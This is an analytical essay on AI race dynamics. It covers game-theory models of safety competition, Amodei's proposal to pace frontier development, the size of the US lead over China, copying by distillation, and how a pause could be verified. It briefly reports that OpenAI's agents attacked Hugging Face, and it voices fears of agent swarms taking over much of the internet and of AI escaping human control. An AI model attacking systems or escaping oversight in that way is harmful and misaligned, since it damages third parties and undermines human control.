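Many AI products pass through two companies, one that trains a general-purpose model and one that adapts it for a use such as medical screening. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models these companies as a generalist and a specialist. In the model, the generalist first brings the technology to some level of safety, which the specialist can then raise. Customers pay more for a safer product, and the two companies share the revenue. Each company's costs rise with the square of the safety it adds.

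In the simplest version, revenue equals the product's final safety level. If the companies split revenue equally and there are no rules, each adds 0.25 to the safety level, which brings it to 0.5, and each makes a profit of about 0.19.

Now suppose a regulator requires the specialist's product to reach a safety level of at least 0.49, which it already exceeds. The generalist now knows the specialist must meet that level regardless, so it contributes nothing and leaves the specialist to do all the work. The generalist's profit rises to about 0.25, the specialist's falls to almost zero, and the product ends up slightly less safe than without the rule.

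Laufer and colleagues prove that, with costs of this kind, however the companies split the revenue between them, some weak rule on the specialist alone will backfire, as long as both get a share. A minimum at or above the unregulated level can't reduce safety, but it may still let the generalist shift most of the cost to the specialist. Minimums for both companies work better. If the generalist must reach 0.5 and the specialist 1, the product's safety doubles and each company's profit rises to 0.25. The companies couldn't rely on a promise to meet these levels, because once the generalist had reached 0.5, the specialist would earn more by stopping at 0.75.

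If the rules are weak, the result counts against regulating only the uses of AI, as Christina Montgomery of IBM proposed to the Senate in 2023. It is less relevant to catastrophic risks. A rule can cause the generalist to stop investing in safety voluntarily only if it was already doing so. In this model it invests because customers pay for safety, and they are less likely to pay when the danger is mainly to other people.

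### States in place of companies

Several recent models treat the racers as countries. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each choose whether to pause or race towards superintelligence, AI far more capable than people at nearly everything. Racing carries an assumed 15 percent risk of catastrophe. The outcome depends on how far ahead the leader is, how much winning is worth, how sure the states are that superintelligence is possible, and how bad a loss of control would be compared with losing the race.

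If both governments think losing control of AI would be bad enough, each pauses out of self-interest. If they fear it less and are nearly level, both race. Between these two cases, both may prefer a joint pause but need to trust each other. In another case, the leader pauses because it is likely to win anyway and fears a catastrophe, while the laggard races because it sees a small chance to overtake. This case most resembles American fears about China.

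Roussel and colleagues argue that a joint pause is becoming more likely because people increasingly see superintelligence as dangerous. Their evidence includes open letters and a poll in which 64 percent of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is safe. The letters and poll are weak evidence of how the American or Chinese government weighs the risk. Two of the researchers work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a moratorium.

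In *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), Stafford, Trager and Dafoe find that a laggard that is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, does not use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two rivals that can change speed at any time while safety research advances steadily. They wrote the model for companies but think it might also apply to the United States and China. When the risk of disaster is low, both rivals race. When it is moderate, they may either race or keep pace with safety research, depending on what each expects the other to do. When it is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium. In the slower equilibrium, a follower still races until it catches up, and the leader may stop and wait for it. A follower that refuses to slow down today might therefore slow down once it catches up.

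The slower equilibrium can exist only if the yearly risk from racing is at least as large as the extra profit growth that racing brings. If racing adds 10 percentage points a year to both companies' profit growth, the risk of disaster must be at least roughly 10 percent a year, which is alarming. Fudenberg and Koh assume that the companies care only about their own profits, and point out that restraint would be easier to sustain if the companies also counted society's losses. A government should count more of those losses than a company does, though not necessarily the ones abroad.

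### What survives when the assumptions change

Most of these models assume a single winner or a very large prize for coming first. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a review, also criticizes the field for this and notes that advanced AI might support several coexisting products. So far, American and Chinese companies have sold competing models side by side. A smaller prize for winning reduces the pressure to cut corners but doesn't remove it. Ignorance is also not always safer than knowledge, because luck alone can reverse whether public or private knowledge is safer.

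The assumption that teams can become safer only by slowing down matters more. In the 2013 model, going from no precautions to full ones sets a team back by one unit of ability. If full precautions delay a developer by two months and it is six months ahead, its lead is worth three units, and it takes full precautions even when *e* = 1 and it knows its rival's ability. If they delay it by a year, its lead is worth only half a unit, and it chooses a safety level of 1/2. The delays estimated earlier range from a few days for publishing safety plans to a month or two for monitoring like OpenAI's, so a developer with a six-month lead could comply and stay ahead. But nobody knows how long it would take to make a much more powerful system safe.

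The 2013 model treats enmity as fixed, though governments can change it. Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing it through joint projects and shared discoveries, while a bitter race could raise it. The finding that hostility makes a race more dangerous holds either way. Their model also rules out a disaster much worse than losing, because *e* must be between 0 and 1 and a disaster always scores 0. Roussel and colleagues drop this limit and so find cases where a state would rather pause even if its rival races.

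Finally, the older models leave out imitation, which matters a great deal for China. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), a follower advances partly through its own research and partly by copying the leader, and copying slows as the gap closes. A leader that stops completely therefore stays ahead for more months than it was leading by. A six-month lead lasts a little over eight months if copying at first provides half of the follower's progress, and about a year if it provides four-fifths. A leader that only slows down stays ahead for good if it moves at least as fast as the follower could by its own research.

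However, Gan assumed the year, taking it from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and worked backwards to find that imitation must provide about 81 percent of the follower's initial progress. This corresponds to setting *d*, the fraction of the leader's lost speed that the follower also loses, to one-half in the earlier formula for a leader that slows down.

Imitation also weakens the reason to race. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) considers companies that publish every finding immediately. None can get ahead, so they slow to the pace they would choose together. Without such openness, three companies in the model go from AI that automates programming to AI that surpasses human scientists in 18 months, while a common rule would extend this to 69 months. A company that slows down alone adds much less time, because its rivals slow down only partly.

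Whichever of these assumptions is changed, the models still predict that rivals who ignore part of the harm they cause will take too much risk. The amount of excess risk depends on numbers that the modellers mostly had to assume. The 18 months and the 75 percent chance of catastrophe that comes with it are also inputs from the AI Futures Project. Roussel and colleagues based their 15 percent on surveys of researchers.

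Formal models also rely partly on guesses about how the players reason. In *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (2025), Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues had language models play developers, regulators and users. The results often differed from game-theoretic predictions, and OpenAI's GPT-4o behaved more optimistically than Mistral Large.

The models show how a race could lead developers to neglect safety, but not whether this is happening between the United States and China. To find out, researchers would need to know how far apart the two countries are in AI development, how many months adequate safety work would add, how much of China's progress comes from imitation, and how much each government would mind losing. So far they have carefully measured only the gap between the two countries.

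## Can a leading country slow down without being overtaken?

A leading country can slow down for a while and stay ahead. How long depends on the size of its lead, how much it slows down and how much its rival learns by copying it. On present estimates, the United States could give up between seven months and a little over a year of progress before China caught up. Laws like California's SB 53 would use a few days of that time, while Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wants to use much more.

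### How much delay a lead allows

As an illustration, suppose the leader is seven months ahead, Epoch AI's average for the American lead since 2023, and both countries would normally advance at the same speed. The table uses the earlier formulas to show how many months pass before the follower catches up.

| Cut in the leader's pace | Follower keeps its own pace | Follower loses half as much speed as the leader |
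| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 700 months | 1,400 months |
| 10% | 70 months | 140 months |
| 50% | 14 months | 28 months |
| Full stop | 7 months | 14 months |

The right-hand column describes a follower that relies partly on copying the leader, and the "half" is only a guess.

A leader that slows by 1 percent for 700 months falls seven months behind its original schedule, and so does one that stops for seven months. A country's lead therefore limits how far it can fall behind schedule without being overtaken, whether it does so quickly or slowly. In the earlier notation, the limit is *L*/(1 − *d*) months.

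The best evidence on copying is an Institute for Progress estimate described in ChinaTalk. Leading American laboratories have about 16 times as much compute as Chinese ones, which on past trends should put them about 13 months ahead. The think tank estimates that distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs, cuts that lead by about six and a half months. The ChinaTalk writer thinks copying as a whole cuts it by slightly more, partly because followers can buy training data more cheaply once it is a few months old. He concludes that the United States could probably regulate on its own without losing its lead.

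His conclusion is plausible, but the evidence on distillation is thin, and it concerns how much copying has helped China in the past. It doesn't show how much China would slow down if America did, since China could keep copying older American advances for a while.

Stopping the copying might not give the leader much more room. Anthropic says early evidence suggests its new safeguards have cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent. If all copying stopped, China's lag might grow to about 13 and a half months, but China would no longer slow down when America did, so the budget would also be about 13 and a half months, compared with 14 months with copying in the table. If China loses only a fifth as much speed as the leader when the leader slows down, the budget with copying is less than nine months, and stopping the copying would help a lot.

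AI that speeds up AI research could raise or lower these figures. METR estimated this autumn that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely with AI's help, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. If AI doubles the leader's speed and the leader then halves it to be careful, a follower without such tools, still moving at last year's speed, never gains on it. But if the follower's speed has doubled too, it closes a gap of seven months of last year's progress in seven months, instead of the 14 in the table.

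The second case could easily happen. Coding makes up much of AI research, and ChinaTalk reports that Chinese companies seem to have copied most in coding, where they are also closest to the Americans. A company can hide its model's reasoning, but customers still see the code the model writes and the tests it runs. However, automated researchers need chips for their experiments, and the United States has far more chips.

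### Amodei's proposal

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called in September for companies to slow the rate at which they make their models more capable. He thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. He changed his mind about slowing down because AI had, since about the summer, been helping to build its successors and making progress much faster, and because OpenAI's agents then attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

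He does not want companies to stop training. He wants them to take enough time to make each model safe, and outsiders to confirm that they have done so. His plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators, such as METR, the kind of access its employees have. They check how it trains its models as well as the finished products, and they report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this step straight away.
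2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress. Some of this would need government support, because it raises legal problems.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Infobae's *CEO de Anthropic culpó a China de ser el "dilema más difícil"* (2026) says this would include limits on military uses of biology and on AI's ability to improve itself.

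The second step is limited by the size of the democracies' lead. In a passage that Qian quotes, Amodei writes that if democracies slow down by more than that, projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party "will pull ahead". He thinks those projects would take the risks that American companies are trying to avoid. He adds that even if nothing went wrong, China could then dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. In a television interview, he called the possibility that China would refuse to slow down the "hardest dilemma".

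He therefore wants to keep the lead "as large as possible". NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* lists his main measures as ending sales of advanced chips to China, cracking down on smuggling and preventing unauthorised distillation. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he also supports limits on chipmaking equipment and better protection against model theft.

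These measures are essential to Amodei's plan because the lead is too short for what he hopes to achieve. He writes that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger. A seven-month lead allows seven months of delay, or 14 if China slows down half as much as America. A two-year delay would require a much longer lead or China's cooperation.

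*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) again rejects a full pause and proposes principles for an American law. Companies would have to assess a model's risks before training it as well as before releasing it, and regulators could block a dangerous model. *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (Common Dreams, 2026) reports that Amodei also suggested a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a powerful new model to develop its successor.

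If a company normally produced a new model every six months and all work on the next one stopped during the wait, its pace would fall by between a quarter and a third. A seven-month lead over an independent follower would then last between 21 and 28 months. The actual slowdown should be smaller, because people could keep working on the successor with older models.

Anthropic also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei called this "substantial", since American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. But Anthropic is continuing some smaller-scale research, and OpenAI and Google can keep going, so America's lead will shrink by less than six weeks, if at all.

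### Washington, the industry and Congress

President Trump and House Speaker Mike Johnson had already responded to the September essay by warning about losing to China. After meeting Xi Jinping later that month, Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, he said the American lead was "at least a year, maybe a year and a half", adding that some people said two years.

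If Trump is right about the lead, America has more room to slow down than Amodei assumes. David Sacks was more consistent, since he estimated a smaller lead and concluded that "every month counts" (quoted by 80,000 Hours). Trump could reply that a lead is worth keeping for its own sake, whatever its size, but then no lead would ever be large enough to justify slowing down.

Treasury secretary Scott Bessent, who had said China could never get ahead by distilling American models, also warned that a Chinese lead would be dangerous. Amodei cites that warning and agrees with it, but he also fears an uncontrolled AI, so he is willing to give up some of the American lead.

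The heads of rival companies were more receptive. Sam Altman agreed on the need to slow down and said OpenAI would also admit outside evaluators. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither man endorsed the full plan. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, says that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported it too. More than 1,300 employees of American frontier companies had already asked the government to support international work on tools for slowing automated AI research, according to Fist and Khan, in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*

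On 30 November, hours after Amodei's second essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how far an AI's intelligence may exceed people's (UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026)). Support from rivals matters because if only one company slows down, another may take the lead.

Some members of Congress think the plan is too weak. Greg Casar, a Democratic representative from Texas, and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill that would permanently ban superintelligent AI. If only the United States adopted a ban, the risk of China overtaking it would be greatest, since a full stop uses up a lead faster than any other policy.

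### Chinese suspicion

Many Chinese commentators took Amodei's plan as an attempt to hold their country back. The Global Times, a state-run newspaper quoted by Alberto, called it an attempt to curb China's AI "through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies". This reaction is understandable, because although Amodei wants China to agree to limits eventually, he wants to deny it chips and access to American models in the meantime.

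ChinaTalk's *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* describes a September blog post by DeepSeek researcher Liu Shengyu that spread widely in China. Liu trusts neither Anthropic nor OpenAI to share the most advanced AI, and especially does not want Anthropic to control it. He expects AI to overtake his own skills soon, but he keeps working because rival companies would build the same systems anyway. "I have no choice but to join the cruel arms race, too," he writes. American opponents of a slowdown make much the same argument about China.

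Liu was giving his own view, and online comments are weak evidence of what Beijing would accept. Scholars at Fudan University in Shanghai were more measured about an earlier Anthropic proposal for a pause. They noted that it would apply only if laboratories in several countries stopped together and could check on each other, so both China and the United States would have to take part. But they also linked the proposal to Anthropic's long campaign to build its position in defence, cybersecurity and public policy.

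*Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, from the newsletter ChinAI, accuses Anthropic of treating its beliefs about China as religious doctrine. It responds to a May paper in which Anthropic imagined two versions of 2028, one with democracies far ahead and one with China close behind, and argued that a close race would be destabilising. That may be true, but a Chinese reader could reasonably object that the only safe future in the paper is one in which China has lost.

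### Doubts about the companies and the race

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but doubts that AI companies can restrain themselves. Anthropic was ahead of its rivals and preparing to go public when Amodei wrote his September essay. Amodei compares outside evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replies in a newsletter summary, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), that bank supervisors have an effect because the government can impose serious penalties.

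Amodei has since accepted part of this and says only a law can make every company comply. The share sale still went ahead on 19 November and raised about $81 billion. Anthropic might well gain from rules that its competitors find harder to follow. That is a good reason for someone other than Anthropic to write them, but it isn't evidence of whether a slowdown would let China overtake.

In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argues against racing now in order to be careful later. He is answering Scott Alexander, who wants to preserve the option of having the more careful companies build dangerous AI as early as they can, use their lead to make it safe, and release it just before less careful rivals catch up. Buterin thinks this amounts to the same thing as open nationalism, because in both cases one group decides that it is good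 and must therefore reach dangerous technology first.

Copying makes Alexander's plan harder to carry out, because competitors will learn some of what the careful companies discover while building their lead. The best defence of the plan is that others will build such systems anyway, and a careful developer without a lead would have no time to work on safety.

The essay *The AI Race Isn't Real* rejects the idea of a race. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States must keep up with China, but asks what a lead would consist of. One country could have the best model while the other has more robots, better cyber defences or more factories using AI. An army of drones needs minerals, components and trained crews as well as AI. He warns that an overwhelming American lead might make Beijing think it was running out of time to act, and cites a 2025 report that China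 might then move against Taiwan or sabotage American AI.

He also accuses Amodei of contradicting himself by fearing that AI will escape human control while assuming that Chinese AI would obey Beijing. This is a little unfair, because Amodei considers both possibilities and thinks each would be dangerous.

A lead can matter even if the race has no finish line. In April 2026, Anthropic had a model that could build complete cyberattacks on its own, and in August a Chinese company released the weights of a model that could do the same. Defenders could use those four months to find and fix weaknesses. Bauschard is right that anyone who fears a Chinese lead should say which ability they mean and how many months' lead would do harm.

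Abiri argues that AI abilities spread so fast that a country which drops its safeguards to move faster gains an advantage for only months. If every country does the same, none gains a lasting lead and all are less safe, which he calls "mutually assured deregulation". As evidence, he says that the performance gap between American and Chinese models fell from nine percent to two percent in 13 months.

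Those percentages are ratios of Arena ratings, and such ratios have no clear meaning. Measured in months, the gap has not closed. Chinese developers have copied one American advance after another since 2023 but are still behind because American companies keep making new ones. A country can therefore keep its lead even if rivals soon copy each advance. Abiri's argument is stronger as a case against giving up a particular safeguard. If dropping a test saves a month once, the country extends its lead by one month but goes without the test for every later model.

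### Spending, protecting or widening the lead

A leading country can most easily avoid the dilemma by choosing rules that barely affect its lead. Disclosure laws qualify if Astral Codex Ten is right that they cost little. Holding finished models back for testing may also qualify. In ChinaTalk's example, waiting an extra six months to release a model deprives followers of about six months of new material to copy, so the real gap may hardly change. But the leader keeps improving its models in private during the wait, so neither kind of rule gives safety researchers the extra year that Amodei wants.

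A government could instead slow its developers only while they are far enough ahead. If they led by seven months, for example, it might limit them until the lead fell below four. That would require a measure of the lead that both sides of American politics trusted. Recent estimates of China's lag run from about two months to more than eight, depending on the test, and companies keep their strongest models private. In ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argues that nobody can measure the frontier.

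Slowing down would also require deciding how large a lead is enough. Qian asked people in Washington this question, and none had a clear answer. Most policies she looked at implied that a bigger lead was always better. She thinks the worry about China is largely psychological, so better test results alone won't settle it. A government could guard against this by announcing in advance how large a lead it would consider enough. Fist and Khan similarly want the United States to prepare now for a slowdown it may never need, using measures that would do little harm if the danger proved overblown.

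Chip controls would give a leading country more time to slow down without being overtaken, because compute is the one key resource in which China meaningfully lags, as Chhabra (2025) told the Senate on Anthropic's behalf. On the Institute for Progress's figures, a sixteenfold compute advantage gives a lead of about 13 months. That advantage is four doublings, so each further doubling would add roughly three months, not counting any lead lost to copying.

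Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei supports three bills on chips, which Mowshowitz also supports. The US government has been more hesitant. Kyle Chan of Brookings told NDTV that Washington "has to tread carefully", because China can restrict rare earths and the American AI boom relies on Chinese parts for data centres. Tighter chip controls may also make China less willing to agree to anything else.

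### What an agreement would have to verify

An agreement with China could in principle allow a slowdown of any length, because neither country would gain on the other. Each would need to know that the other was complying. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that a slowdown among frontier AI companies has to be "predictable" and "verifiable." Governments that distrust each other need this even more.

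Training compute is the easiest thing to limit, since it depends on chips that inspectors can count. Governments could declare their large data centres and check each other's lists against chip sales, satellite images and electricity use. In 2023, the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips should occasionally save a copy of the model they are training, so that inspectors could check what the chips were used for. Developers would keep records of each training run, and inspectors could rerun parts of it to see whether the recorded training produces the saved copies.

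Inspectors would not have to examine every chip. If a forbidden project used 5 percent of a country's declared chips, a random check of 60 would have about a 95 percent chance of including at least one of the project's chips.

Undeclared chips are harder to monitor. With the performance assumed earlier for Sarvam's chips, about 16,000 H100s could carry out 10²⁶ operations in six months. That much computation is California's threshold, and more than any Chinese company had used for a released model by October 2026. Yet 16,000 is less than 3 percent of the number of chips that Epoch AI thinks smugglers had brought into China by the end of 2025. A data centre of that size would use roughly 20 megawatts, no more than many factories do.

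A limit on compute also weakens over time. If developers learn to get the same results from half as much compute each year, the amount of useful training allowed under a fixed cap doubles each year. Limits on using AI to improve AI would be even harder to check, because the work looks much like ordinary programming. Someone would have to see inside the laboratories, as Amodei's evaluators do. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles offers a precedent, since it let American and Soviet inspectors watch the gates of each other's missile plants. But a missile leaving a factory is much easier to recognise than a forbidden experiment, and an inspector inside an AI laboratory could learn its secrets.

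A country with a large enough lead can accept imperfect verification of a joint pause. If the United States is seven months ahead and takes two months to discover that China has broken the pause, it can start again with about five months of its lead left, provided AI hasn't greatly sped up Chinese research in the meantime. Because China is behind, a secret American project would widen the gap, so China would need faster or more thorough inspections than the United States. A pause would also keep China in second place, so it would probably want something in return, such as access to chips.

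### What governments have agreed so far

Governments had agreed on very little of this by early December 2026. Trump and Xi met in Washington in September and set up a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on the technology's risks and benefits, and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other (The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026)). Before the meeting, Trump said he wanted to leave superintelligence "exactly where it is", and that China wanted the same. Xi said the two countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Afterwards, Trump said he was "not looking to open it up" to China, which would rule out most forms of inspection.

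Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the US and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) also quotes his warning to "harbor no illusions" about their differences. Shared tests would help with a later agreement, because both sides would at least be measuring the same things.

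Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said they had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions by itself (Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026)). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement released after the talks included this. In 2024, Biden and Xi made a narrower commitment, covering only decisions to use nuclear weapons. Neither promise slows the development of AI, and it would be very hard for one army to check how another makes its decisions.

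Other countries have tried to agree on AI safety without the two leaders, the United States and China. On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security with ten companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. According to The Next Web, they committed to outside testing "where appropriate" and to sharing warnings about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. Google and Meta did not sign either.

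On 23 November the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight. Trump has said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence.
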